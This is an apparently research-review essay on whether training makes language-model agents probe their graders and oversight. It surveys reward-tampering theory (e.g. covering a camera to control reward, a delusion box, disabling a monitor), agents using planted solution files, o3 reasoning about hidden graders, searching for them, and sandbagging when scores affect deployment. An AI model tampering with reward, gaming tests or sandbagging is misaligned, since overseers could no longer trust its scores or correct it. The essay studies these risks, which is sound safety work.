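Wan and colleagues also designed a fitness task that more closely resembles the eight-answer example. Each simulated user has 20 attributes, such as age, job and hobbies. The target is the right exercise plan, which depends on five of them. The other 15 are like the monitor in that the agent can learn them but earns nothing for doing so. They ran this task with a scripted agent, which succeeded 88% of the time. That result shows that the task is workable, but not what a trained agent would ask about.

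A bonus with the right ending is no longer a shaping bonus if the developer clips it. Auzina and colleagues, for example, reward turns that raise the model's belief in the secret word but don't subtract anything for turns that lower it. With this clipping, the agent in the earlier example whose uncertainty rose from 4 bits to 5 would be rewarded for removing 7 bits when it had removed only 6. Rescaling each turn's reward against other attempts, as Wang and colleagues do, also breaks the cancellation.

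The theorem also concerns optimal policies, and real training stops well before finding one. Which suboptimal policy the agent ends up with depends on what was rewarded during training. Optimal policies can also tie. If reading the log carries no penalty and there is no shortcut, an agent that reads it and an agent that ignores it both get the best possible score. Shaping preserves the tie, but an agent that gains 1 bit of reward immediately and loses it ten turns later may well settle into reading the log.

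Two policies that do equally well on the training tasks can behave differently on other tasks. For example, habitually reading logs gains an agent nothing on tasks without a shortcut, but becomes valuable when a task has one. A result about only the training tasks can't rule out this later benefit.

### Testing where the reward comes from

An agent might have reason to probe its grader even if it earns no reward for gaining information. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would come to see the delivery of reward as its goal and would interfere with how people deliver it. They explain the idea for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation.

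In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera sees. Past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number in front of the camera, so the agent can't tell from experience which one it should try to raise. It can find out by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. When it does this, its reward is the number on the paper, so from then on it does best by controlling what the camera sees.

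The experiment could hardly have ended differently, because the agent receives only messages and, as Cohen and colleagues put it more abstractly, can never separate a message from what it is about. Ordinary training has the same ambiguity. If the answer key in the eight-answer example contains a mistake, an agent earns the outcome reward by giving the mistaken answer. The rules "name the correct answer" and "name the answer in the key" fit nearly all of the agent's experience equally well, and where they differ, matching the key scores higher. Information-gain rewards that rely on a known answer share this ambiguity, because the training program measures belief in whatever answer it has stored.

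Whether the test is worth running depends on the value of the information it provides. Suppose the box shows 0.6 as long as the agent keeps working, the agent considers the two explanations equally likely, and running the test means losing one step's reward. If the reward follows the camera, a piece of paper with a 1 on it adds 0.4 to the reward on every later step. The agent loses 0.6 by running the test and gains an average of 0.2 for each remaining step, so the test is worth running if more than three steps remain. If the agent gives the camera explanation only a 1% chance, the test is worth running only if more than 150 steps remain.

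Those two quantities, the agent's starting beliefs and how far ahead it plans, are also where the argument is most open to attack. In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen goes through the six assumptions behind the paper and considers when each would fail. Two of them concern whether an agent could take control of its reward and beat people who tried to stop it. The other four bear on whether it would run the test at all:

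- It comes up with hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
- It isn't strongly biased against the idea that its goal concerns the physical machinery that delivers reward.
- The test is possible, and cheap whichever explanation is true.

An agent that has only seen chessboards would probably fail the condition about bias, because a world that consists of a chess game is much simpler to describe than one that contains a computer, a simulated chess game and a memory cell recording who won. A coding agent could easily suspect that its score comes from a script, because it works among test scripts, log files and other programs, and has read a great deal about how people grade software.

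The condition about what the agent gives up to run the test fails for a myopic agent, which considers only the near future, because the test takes too much of the time it cares about. It also fails for an agent that has stopped learning. The argument is harder to apply to today's language models because developers normally update a model's weights between attempts. The agent often sees no reward while it is working, so it may have nothing to compare with the paper in front of the camera. It can still learn within an attempt from its context, such as test results or error messages. The argument is therefore stronger for a coding agent that can run its tests and watch the score change than for one that submits its work once and gets no feedback.

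Cohen also accepts that training an agent to stay close to human behaviour could stop it from weighing the value of learning so coldly. He notes that researchers already use this kind of constraint for reasons unrelated to safety, but he expects it to become much less useful once agents are generally better than people.

A more basic objection is that an agent trained with a reward needn't be trying to get reward. A chess program, for example, could play superbly by trying to win at chess. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. It can't know in advance what counts as success in a new game, so it has to use the reward to work that out. Having learned this strategy in the games, it would consider using it elsewhere.

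The reply supports the claim that agents will probe more strongly than it supports Cohen's conclusion. It gives a good reason to expect such an agent to investigate how a game awards points, but a player can study the scoring rules closely and still have no interest in points gained by editing the scoreboard. The argument for probing requires neither that interest nor an information-gain reward. The ordinary reward is enough to make the test worthwhile, which strengthens the case that advanced agents will probe but weakens the case that information-gain training would be the reason.

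### Agents whose only goal is knowledge

At the other extreme, *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes an idealised agent with no teacher and no reward except information. Its goal is to explore its whole world as well as possible. The agent considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, gives each a starting weight, and rules out those that its observations contradict. It chooses actions so that as little weight as possible will remain at some future time.

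*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compares this agent with three others when each has a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with anything it likes. An agent that maximises reward sets the box to show the maximum reward. If it would otherwise expect an average reward of 0.6, it does so by the time it is 71% sure that the box exists. An agent with a fixed goal sets the box to show that goal achieved, and an agent that tries to predict its observations sets it to show something predictable.

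The knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. It already knows what it told the box to show, so seeing the output rules out no possibilities. In the eight-answer example, an agent that writes "the answer is 5" in a file and reads it back still has eight equally likely answers. Orseau told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that knowledge may be the only non-trivial goal an agent can't fake by manipulating its environment.

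Ring and Orseau present much of their reasoning as "arguments" rather than proofs. They claim that an ideal version of the agent, which already knows what its actions will do, won't use the box consistently, and they expect the version that has to learn to behave similarly.

This agent does well on deception, but it would readily probe its training and oversight. Ring and Orseau describe it as "interested in every part of its environment", which includes graders and monitors. Its target is even broader than the whole hidden state in the eight-answer example, so it has a reason to read the log whether or not there is a shortcut. The relevance premise holds most clearly for this agent, which has no reward to gain by cheating.

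As Orseau acknowledged to Muehlhauser, the original version works only in worlds with no randomness, where every surprise rules something out. In a random world it treats noise as information, so television static can trap it too. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls this version entropy-seeking and contrasts it with an information-seeking version, which maximises expected KL. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter introduced the information-seeking version in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013). They showed that it doesn't treat noise as information and learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take.

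Language-model agents lack the safeguards that keep these ideal agents from fooling themselves. An ideal agent remembers everything it has done, but a language model can write a guess in its notes, lose the conversation in which it made the guess, and later treat the note as evidence. In the theory, the agent's own beliefs also determine how much it has learned. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, a separate model measures this, and the agent can influence that model's judgments.

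This may have happened when Wan and colleagues used an entropy-based bonus, which increases when the measuring model becomes more certain, whether or not it is right. The teacher did especially well with students who liked hands-on activities and especially badly with those who preferred stories. In one conversation, it insisted on hands-on work after the student had asked for stories. Wan and colleagues interpret this as the teacher trying to convince the measuring model that every student was the same type. But the teacher trained without any bonus did something similar, so the entropy bonus may not have been the main cause of the behaviour and may only have failed to correct it.

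### Learning about a grader and tampering with it

In the magic-box example, the agent both learns how its reward works and interferes with it. Influence diagrams help to separate the two. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a square for each of the agent's decisions, a diamond for its reward, and a circle for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision means that the agent knows whatever the arrow comes from when it makes that decision.

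For the eight-answer example with the shortcut, the part of the diagram that involves the monitor has these links:

- check the log → log entry seen
- monitor's status → log entry seen
- log entry seen ⇢ final action
- final action → score
- monitor's status → score

An agent has an instrumental goal to influence something if it can and doing so raises its reward. Everitt and colleagues use two rules to identify such goals from a diagram. First, an agent can have such a goal only if the thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. Second, if every path from the thing to the reward passes through one of the agent's later actions, the only reason to influence it is to make it more informative.

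Here, no arrow leads from the agent to the monitor's status, so the agent can't gain by trying to change it. What the agent sees in the log affects the score only through its own final action, so it has a reason to make that observation informative but no reason to falsify it. Removing the shortcut also removes the arrow from the monitor's status to the score, and the log is then no longer useful to the agent.

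If the agent can instead switch the monitor off, the diagram has a new arrow from the agent's decision to the monitor's status, and from there a path to the score that doesn't depend on the agent learning anything. An agent that switches the monitor off can always use the shortcut safely and score 1, a gain of 0.875 over guessing, which is twice what it gains from knowing the monitor's status. Learning about a monitor and disabling it are connected in practice, since an agent usually has to find a monitor before it can disable it.

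Everitt and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of reward tampering. An agent can tamper with the reward function, for example by rewriting the test script or influencing the feedback that people use to train the grader. It can also tamper with the function's input, as with the delusion box, so that an unchanged script receives false information about the work. Their diagrams can rule out an instrumental goal but can't prove that an agent has one, because an arrow only means that an effect is possible.

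The distinction is harder to draw when the agent learns what its reward is by asking people. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Success as a banker earns a reward of 10, and success as a doctor earns 1. If the parents are certain to agree, the child only learns which goal to adopt by asking either of them. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask, and will ask the mother to get the higher reward.

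Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's choice of action can change, on average, what it ends up learning about its goal. Honest learning isn't riggable, for the same reason that an ideal reasoner's expected probability after a test equals its probability before it. The teacher that treated every student as a hands-on learner would be rigging the process if it moved the measuring model's estimates in the same direction regardless of the student.

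Passing the condition doesn't guarantee that the agent is only learning. In another of the paper's examples, a coin decides whether an agent plays chess as White or Black, and the agent is supposed to be rewarded if that colour wins. Before the coin lands, the agent can swap which colour's win is rewarded without changing which side it plays. The chance that it is rewarded for a White win is still 50%, so on average nothing has changed, but the agent is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier.

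For a coding agent, opening the test script could belong to either category, depending on what the agent can do next. Developers can make the grader's files read-only, which stops the agent from raising its score by changing them but still lets it read the answer key. Moving the files to another machine prevents both, although the agent may still learn something about the grader from the results it gets back.

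## Whether trained information-seeking transfers to new situations

An answer-targeted reward normally doesn't reward an agent for learning about a monitor, so it can teach the agent to probe one only if a habit learned on other questions carries over. Suppose a developer trains the coding agent to track down bugs in payment programs. The new situation most similar to this training is a new bug in another payment program. A less similar one is a new kind of question that someone still assigns, such as why a customer's car shakes. The least similar is a question that nobody assigned, such as how the grading script works. The argument depends on transfer to this last kind of situation, and most published tests cover only the first two.

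*MISR* (Fronsdal and Lindner, 2024), a set of tests of how agents reason about themselves and their surroundings, makes a similar distinction. In "directed exploration", an agent receives questions about a Linux computer and searches the machine for the answers. In "undirected exploration", it explores first and sees the questions afterwards. Even then, the agent knows that questions are coming, whereas a coding agent isn't told to expect questions about its grading script. Some of the other *MISR* tasks come closer to the furthest distance. In one, the agent has to solve a long series of arithmetic problems but has too few messages to finish them, so it can succeed only by finding a configuration file and raising the message limit. No model passed the hardest versions of the tests in 2024.

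### New secrets in a familiar game

Over the shortest distance, the evidence for transfer is good. Auzina and colleagues trained their Twenty Questions models on 1,000 secret words and tested them on 433 others. After each turn, the training program adds this bonus to the agent's reward:

bonus = λ × max(log(new belief / old belief), 0)

The belief is the probability the model assigns to the true word, and λ sets the weight of the bonus. The bonus is clipped at zero, as described earlier, so a question that lowers the belief is not penalized.

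With this bonus, the smaller model (1.7 billion parameters) found 24.8% of the new words, compared with 16.5% for the same model trained on outcomes alone. The larger model (4 billion) improved by about nine percentage points, as described earlier. The skill also carried over when the game changed. When stronger models answered the questions, the larger model still found 31% to 38% of the words, about twice as many as before reinforcement learning. With 50 turns instead of 20, its lead over the outcome-only version grew to 26 percentage points.

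Auzina and colleagues got the best results with the weight λ at 0.1. Training collapsed at 0.5 and above, perhaps because the agent could then gain far more from large changes in belief than from winning the game. A win earns 2 points, and the logarithm for a single turn can reach about 24, so one exceptional question can earn 2.4 points at a weight of 0.1 and 12 points at 0.5. A developer who wants a working agent therefore has a practical reason to keep λ small.

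Two other settings have opposite implications for the argument about probing. Clipping the bonus at zero gave more stable training and better results than the alternatives tested, including no clipping, so developers have a reason to prefer a version that lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping. However, the small penalty for each turn made more difference than any of the other signals meant to stabilise training, and it discourages detours such as inspecting a grader.

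### New kinds of assigned question

Auzina and colleagues also tested the Twenty Questions models on four kinds of task not used in their training. In one, the model guesses a person's home city, and in another it solves a murder with five suspects by asking for information about the case. In the customer-service task, it finds the fault behind a complaint. In the personalization task, it has to learn enough about a user to give a well-suited answer. The table shows how many percentage points higher the models trained with the bonus scored than those trained on outcomes alone, counting one attempt per task.

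| Task | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions, new words | 8.3 | 9.4 |
| Guess My City | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| Murder Mystery | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| Customer service | 5.1 | 11.1 |

On personalization, which a judge scores from 1 to 10, the improvement was up to 15%.

One of the printed conversations shows what carried over. A simulated customer complains that a car vibrates when idling, and the hidden cause is a worn engine mount. The larger model trained with the bonus asks whether the engine itself is shaking, then asks about the oil, spark plugs, fuel system and transmission, and reaches the engine mount on its tenth question. The outcome-only model asks what make the car is and never gets past identifying the car. It goes through six Honda models, while the simulated customer alternates between owning a Honda and owning a Toyota, and runs out of turns.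 This is only one example, chosen for the paper, but it matches the gap in the scores.

These are real gains on unfamiliar tasks, and the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the bonus. However, the outcome-only models also received the same credit for every turn in an attempt, while the others received credit turn by turn. The bigger limitation is that every task specified what the agent had to find out. A designer had chosen the city, the culprit and the broken part as things to discover, as with the student's preference in Wan and colleagues' teaching experiment. Auzina and colleagues describe the skill as "task-agnostic", but their tests support that only for tasks of this kind.

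Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, tested the same distance with a wider range of tasks. Their method, PAPRIKA, uses ten groups of games and puzzles. Some are conversations, such as Twenty Questions and customer service. Others are logic games that a program runs, such as Wordle, Battleship and Minesweeper. Training has three steps:

1. A model with 8 billion parameters attempts each task many times, with its randomness turned up so that the attempts differ.
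2. The model learns to imitate the successful attempts.
3. For each task, the training program pairs the success that took the fewest turns with a randomly chosen attempt that failed or took much longer. It then makes the model more likely to produce the first and less likely to produce the second.

Nothing in this process measures uncertainty. The model learns to prefer quick success, and gathers information better only because quick success requires it.

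Tajwar and colleagues trained a model on ten groups of tasks, and its success rate on new tasks from those groups rose by 47% of its original value. They then trained it on nine groups and tested it on the tenth. In one group, the agent has 20 chances to press coloured buttons that pay out at different hidden rates, and must then name the best one. After training on only the other nine groups, the model's success rate on this task rose from 42.25% to 62.25%. On Mastermind, where the agent has to deduce a four-digit code, the model hardly improved. Training on 100,000 ordinary conversations didn't produce the same benefits and left the model performing poorly, so practice at long conversations doesn't explain the results.

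Tajwar and colleagues use "curiosity" in their title in a narrow sense. They want an agent to gather "only the information required to solve a given task". Their training fits this definition because it favors the shortest successes, which teaches a model to stop asking once it knows enough. An agent with that habit would inspect its grader if that were the fastest way to succeed, but would otherwise have no reason to.

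Tajwar and colleagues show in an appendix that their training environments sometimes offered faster ways to succeed. In four of the ten groups, another language model plays the environment. The agent can talk this model into mistakes, and the model can also make them unprompted. The researchers read 200 randomly chosen successes from these groups and found what they call environment hacking in three of the 200. In the example they print, the agent guesses that the secret city is Santiago de Cuba and says that this is its final question. The simulator replies that the guess is wrong and that the city was Camagüey, although its instructions say never to reveal the name. A second model meant to catch such errors missed this one.

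"Hacking" is a strong word for a wrong guess that happened to draw out the answer, and three cases in 200 are no evidence that the agent was looking for leaks. But the training would favour an agent that did look for them, because a leaked answer can let it succeed very quickly. Deng and colleagues had the same problem with simulated customers who revealed too much. The outcome reward alone could therefore lead an agent from asking assigned questions to learning about the environment's weaknesses.

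### When the skill stays where it was taught

Deng and colleagues' own results on transfer are positive but small. They trained their question-asking model on 500 records of retail customer service and tested it on airline customer service, which has different tools and procedures. With the information-gain reward, success rose from 16.5% to 18.3% on new retail tasks and from 14.3% to 17.3% on airline tasks. The airline set has only 50 tasks, so a three-point gain amounts to one or two more successes per run. The comparison with a version rewarded when a judge liked its questions is more informative. That version did equally well on retail tasks, but its success on airline tasks fell to 8.0%. In this one small test, training the model to learn the customer's goal transferred better than training it to ask questions that looked good.

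The clearest negative result comes from Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*. They built a small program that keeps exact or near-exact probabilities and always asks the question with the highest expected information gain, then trained a language model to imitate it on three tasks: recommending a film after learning someone's tastes, working out hidden logic circuits by testing inputs, and guessing a secret word. The model improved greatly within those tasks, going from solving none of the circuit problems to solving 93% of them, and from 32 attempts per secret word to 3.4. Imitating a program that chose its questions by information gain also produced better models than imitating one that chose them at random.

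But when Li and colleagues trained a model on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, they found little transfer. The model didn't carry over its learned way of asking questions or the underlying rule of preferring the most informative one. A model can evidently choose very informative questions about circuits and words without having learned a general habit of preferring informative questions.

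Tajwar and colleagues started from the same language model and did find transfer, so the base model can't explain the difference. The range of training tasks probably matters, because nine groups of tasks, several of them closely related, are more likely to teach a model something general than two tasks with almost nothing in common. The methods also differ, since Li and colleagues' model copied a teacher and never practised for reward. Commercial agents trained on thousands of varied environments are closer in range to Tajwar and colleagues' tasks, so transfer between assigned questions is more likely in real products than the negative result alone suggests.

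### Training that teaches agents to ask less

Reinforcement learning can also make agents worse at gathering information. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents with an outcome reward on tasks where they had to ask questions first. In one task, the agent interviews a simulated patient and then chooses a diagnosis from a list. The agents' scores went up during training, but their questions became no more informative and sometimes less so.

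To find out how much the agent relied on the patient, Zou and colleagues replaced every reply with "Unknown". This lowered the agent's accuracy from 41.25% to 30.5% before reinforcement learning and from 61% to 55.5% afterwards, a drop about half as large. The agent also became more stubborn after training, with a measure of how consistently it stuck to its beliefs rising from 78.7 to 92.8.

Their explanation is that being bad at asking questions makes it harder to learn to interpret the answers, and vice versa. Suppose the agent asks what medicines the patient takes and learns that the patient has been on isoniazid for six months. If the agent can't work out what that implies, the good question leads to the same diagnosis as a useless one and earns no more reward. The agent therefore doesn't learn to ask good questions, so it rarely sees useful replies and gets little practice interpreting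 them. It can still raise its score by guessing better from the information it had at the start.

Zou and colleagues fixed this by giving more credit to the individual steps that helped. They marked each question as good if the reply contained something new and bad if it didn't, then moved credit within each attempt from the bad questions to the good ones. On a hard set of troubleshooting problems, this raised one model's success rate from 21% to 36%. Adding a second set of marks, for whether the agent's confidence in the truth had risen, brought it to 42%. In most of their tests, agents trained with some wrong marks still did better than agents trained on outcomes alone.

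This result counts against the idea that ordinary training makes agents seek more and more information, since here an outcome reward taught agents to manage with less. That doesn't always happen, because Auzina and colleagues' outcome-only models did improve at Twenty Questions. The result also suggests that giving credit for informative actions changes behaviour in a way that rewarding outcomes alone may not, as anyone worried about information-gain rewards would expect. But the behaviour this credit restored was asking patients and customers about the problem at hand.

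### Solutions that nobody told the agent to look for

Engländer tested a case much closer to the furthest distance. The method, solution injection, adds a complete, working solution to each task in an existing benchmark, placed where the agent is likely to come across it. Nobody tells the agent that a solution exists. In two of the three benchmarks, the solution is a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In the third, AppWorld, where agents carry out everyday chores through simulated apps, it is an extra command whose help page says it "returns the complete solution to this task".

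The experiment then records whether the solution appeared in something the agent read, and whether the agent went on to open, run or request it. The table adds a third benchmark to the figures given earlier and shows the range across three models, as a share of all runs.

| Benchmark | Came across the solution | Used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real bugs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
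| AppWorld (chores in simulated apps) | over 90% | under 7% |

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b saw AppWorld's help page in 97.5% of runs and requested the solution in 0.5%. In one run, it listed the available apps in its reasoning, including "solution" between a note-taking app and a bill-splitting app, and kept looking for the phone commands.

A planted solution is an easier test of curiosity than a grading script because it is plainly labelled, takes one command to open, and would complete the assigned task. An agent that doesn't open it seems unlikely to look for facts about its overseers that are irrelevant to its work.

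Once agents in the Terminal-Bench runs had come across the solution, though, they often used it. The rate was 46% for gpt-oss-120b and about 63% for the other two models. Over ten attempts at each task, gpt-oss-120b used the solution at least once on 82.5% of tasks. Reinforcement learning over many attempts can therefore turn a shortcut that an agent takes only occasionally into a habit.

### What makes agents follow up

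gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of Terminal-Bench runs with a low reasoning budget, 28% with a medium budget and 37% with a high one. The share of solutions it used after finding them also rose, from 18% to 46%, so finding more solutions by working longer doesn't fully explain the increase. On AppWorld, extra reasoning made almost no difference.

Agents with only a command line followed up on the solution more often than agents that also had a dedicated file editor. On SWE-Bench, adding the editor cut gpt-oss-120b's use of the solution from 17% to 11% in one agent program and from 16% to 8% in another, though the editor generally helped with bug-fixing. It also reduced follow-up in a model fine-tuned without it. Engländer suggests that agents with a specialised tool tend to use it without looking around first.

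With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the Terminal-Bench solution in 23% of runs. Telling it to explore before starting raised that to 29%, and telling it to investigate every file it discovered raised it to 37%. The main Terminal-Bench results all use the last prompt, so those agents were explicitly told to investigate files like the solution. The 23% is a better guide to what this model does without such instructions.

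Engländer fine-tuned a model from the company Cohere on three different sets of tasks. When trained only on AppWorld chores, the model solved 44% of those chores on the first try, compared with 34.5% when trained on a broad mix of command-line tasks. It was also less likely to request the solution in AppWorld (3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3%). Narrow training seems to teach an agent a routine that makes it less likely to respond to something unexpected.

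Engländer also compared the model trained on command-line tasks with one trained on fixing bugs, and concludes that curiosity doesn't transfer between domains. The results seem to support this in only one direction. On the bug-fixing benchmark, transfer was weak, with the command-line model using the solution in 14.8% of runs and the bug-fixing model in 21.5%. But the bug-fixing model did nearly as well on command-line tasks as the model trained on them, using the solution in 47.5% of runs compared with 50.3%. It came across fewer solutions there, but was slightly more likely to use one once it had seen it. These comparisons rely on a single training run of the bug-fixing model.

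Engländer also tried to teach curiosity directly by fine-tuning on three kinds of examples: those with unusually curious opening moves, those where files vanished and reappeared halfway through, and those where the agent had to recover from sabotage. None made agents use the solutions more often.

### Restraint, habit and stronger models

An agent might leave a solution unused because it thinks using it would be cheating or because it suspects a trap. Engländer looked for deliberate avoidance by having a second model read the agent's reasoning for three turns after each discovery and sort the runs into five categories. The second model found no runs in which the agent suspected a trap. In its reasoning on Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b ignored the solution in half the runs, mentioned it without acting on it in another 45%, and stated a preference for its own approach in about 5%. On SWE-Bench,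 more than 96% of the runs contained no mention of the solution.

Two further results suggest that the agents weren't deliberately holding back. They were just as likely to use the solution when its file was called README.md, a name that agents open routinely and have no reason to distrust. And when the experimenters interrupted gpt-oss-120b just as it found the solution and asked it to consider whether anything it had seen might be relevant, its use of the solution rose from 37% to 53%. A reminder alone shouldn't change the behavior of an agent that is holding back on principle, although some agents might have taken the reminder as permission.

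The evidence doesn't rule out restraint. None of the five categories covered agents that thought using the solution would be cheating, so any such cases would have been counted as a preference for working independently. Silence is also ambiguous, since Heidari and colleagues found that models can internally distinguish tests from real use without writing about it. The prompts may have discouraged agents as well. On SWE-Bench, the agent receives a list of steps (find the relevant code, reproduce the error, edit the source, check the fix), so an agent that keeps to the list and never opens a stray file is following its instructions.

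Habit is the more likely explanation, and Engländer largely agrees. In the successful examples that agents learn from, each command returns the kind of thing the agent was looking for, so the agent learns to fetch what it expects and overlook anything else. Such habits are evidence against the claim that current agents are curious, but they are weak evidence about what different training could produce. The reminder shows that agents can follow up, and training that rewarded following up might bring out that ability.

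These findings also may not extend to the best agents of late 2026. The experiments used gpt-oss-120b, two versions of GLM and Cohere's fine-tuned model, none of which is among the strongest now available. The effect of the reasoning budget suggests that better agents might follow up more, but the results from the two GLM versions are mixed. The newer version used the solution more often than the older one on Terminal-Bench (50% of runs versus 35%) but less often on AppWorld (0.3% versus 2.5%). The newer version solves 63% of AppWorld tasks without help, so it often has little to gain from a solution. A capable agent could therefore seem incurious on easy tasks and behave differently on hard ones, and some agents have been recorded seeking out answer keys without being told to.

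None of these studies ran the most direct test of the premise, which would combine an information-gain reward with unassigned information that agents could choose to open. Auzina and colleagues trained with an information-gain reward but assigned all the questions. Engländer left unassigned facts for agents to find but trained the agents to imitate short successes. A planted solution would be a poor choice for the combined test, because an answer-targeted reward already rewards the agent for opening it. Something like the monitor's log in the eight-answer example would be better, because it is easy to read and useless for the task. If an agent trained with the information-gain reward opened that log more often than an otherwise identical agent trained only on outcomes, the habit would have transferred from assigned questions to the agent's own oversight.

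## How reasoning about grading and oversight grows during training

If training makes an agent interested in its own oversight, that interest should grow as training continues. The best measurements of this come from ordinary reinforcement learning without an information-gain reward. They mostly cover what models write about oversight rather than what they do to learn about it.

The most detailed evidence is in an OpenAI study, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026). The paper takes the word "metagaming" from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI.

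### A stretch of o3's training

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied o3, an earlier OpenAI model that writes out a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. They compared how versions of the model from different points in one stretch of training reasoned on the same tests. During that stretch, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to make the model more capable and had not yet begun any safety or alignment training.

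Some of these were alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend when it has a reason not to. The others were capability tests, drawn from OpenAI's internal collections of hard engineering tasks. OpenAI had not trained the model on alignment tests.

One measure, alignment-evaluation awareness, is the share of answers in which the model's reasoning mentions that it may be in an alignment test. The released o3, for example, sometimes writes things like "This looks like a test of alignment". This share rose from 2% to 20.6% on the alignment tests but stayed at zero on the capability tests, so the model wasn't just learning to call everything an alignment test.

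To measure metagaming, a second language model classified each chain of thought by whether it contained reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario. Metagaming rose on both the alignment and capability tests.

Metagaming is the broader category. A model that obeys an instruction only because a monitor might catch it is metagaming, whether it thinks it is in training, in a test or in real use. A model can still be metagaming when it is wrong about its oversight. For example, it might correctly recognise an alignment test but conclude that the test rewards obeying a dangerous request, when the right response is to refuse. Reasoning about oversight that the scenario itself fully describes doesn't count, so a coding agent that plans around hidden tests the user told it about is not metagaming.

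Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed a broad category because the model's reasoning had become hard to interpret. In one answer, the model guessed that its score might depend on certain keywords and called its surroundings both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". By the end of this stretch, they found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

One test gives the model a software problem that has no solution, to check whether it falsely reports success. The model reasoned about whether "hidden tests" would run after it submitted its work and catch its workaround. In another test, the model was instructed not to use code for its calculations. It reasoned that anyone reading the conversation would see any code it ran, so it decided to follow the instruction. Metagaming led to good behaviour in that case, but perhaps only because the model expected to be caught.

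### Length, ability and incentive

Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked whether the model mentioned graders more often simply because it was writing more. In a test where the model has to log readings that exceed a permitted limit and is under pressure to falsify them, metagaming rose steadily during training while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same.

Over the same period, the model did not improve significantly at judging whether transcripts the researchers showed it came from tests or from real use. This suggests that training made the model more inclined to think about tests without making it much better at recognising them. That is relevant to the action premise because probing depends on an agent's inclination to investigate as well as its ability.

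The third comparison changed the model's incentives. In the first version of the test, the model answers questions after learning that it is being evaluated and that developers won't deploy it if it scores above a certain threshold, so it has a reason to sandbag (do worse on purpose). In the second version, developers won't deploy it if it scores *below* the threshold, so it has no reason to sandbag. Reasoning about evaluation increased significantly during training in the first version but not in the second, under a wide range of definitions of such reasoning.

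As with the shortcut in the eight-answer example, the model reasoned more about evaluation only when it had something to gain by it. If o3 had been developing a general curiosity about oversight, this reasoning should have increased in both versions. This is only one test, but it is evidence against such a curiosity.

More metagaming didn't reliably mean worse behaviour. In another test, the model privately fills in a survey about the powers it would like in a future deployment, then gives a copy to a safety board that will deny it upgrades if its answers seem too power-seeking. As training went on, the model considered more kinds of oversight and more theories about what the test rewarded, but its rate of misbehaviour fluctuated and ended close to where it began. Successful cheating on the training tasks also stayed very rare, so frequent success at beating graders doesn't explain why the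 model was thinking about them.

These counts depend on recognising metagaming in text that became increasingly strange. The researchers had to read many transcripts to notice that the model had begun to use "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was observing or scoring it. It also used "Redwood", apparently after the safety organisation Redwood Research, for many things related to testing and deception. In the five alignment tests the researchers studied most closely, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". A search for obvious words such as "reward" would have missed some of this reasoning, and perhaps more of it late in training.

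### From reasoning to searching

As the model reasoned more explicitly about reward, it also searched its environment more often for a "grader" that it assumed was there. Of the changes Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe, this is the closest to probing.

An agent might search for a project's tests just to run them on its own changes, as engineers often do, without any interest in how it will be scored. The evidence here is stronger than a file search alone because the model's reasoning about reward increased at the same time.

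This result supports the action premise, but it makes attribution harder, because Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe the training only as reinforcement learning for capabilities and don't mention a reward for reducing uncertainty.

### After alignment training

OpenAI trained o3 for alignment before releasing it. The table compares the model at the end of capabilities training with the released version on the three tests for which Schoen and Nitishinskaya give exact figures.

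| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible software task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Answering questions with a reason to sandbag | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Logging readings over the limit | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Metagaming barely changed on the software task and more than doubled on the sandbagging test. The researchers call the sandbagging result rare, and think the released model misbehaved on that test at least partly because of how a high score would affect its deployment.

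The apparent success with logging has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to keep honest logs for the right reasons and stopped thinking about who was checking, or it may have kept thinking about this without writing it down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which is right. Heidari and colleagues' results make the second explanation harder to dismiss, because the models they studied distinguished tests from real use internally but almost never mentioned it.

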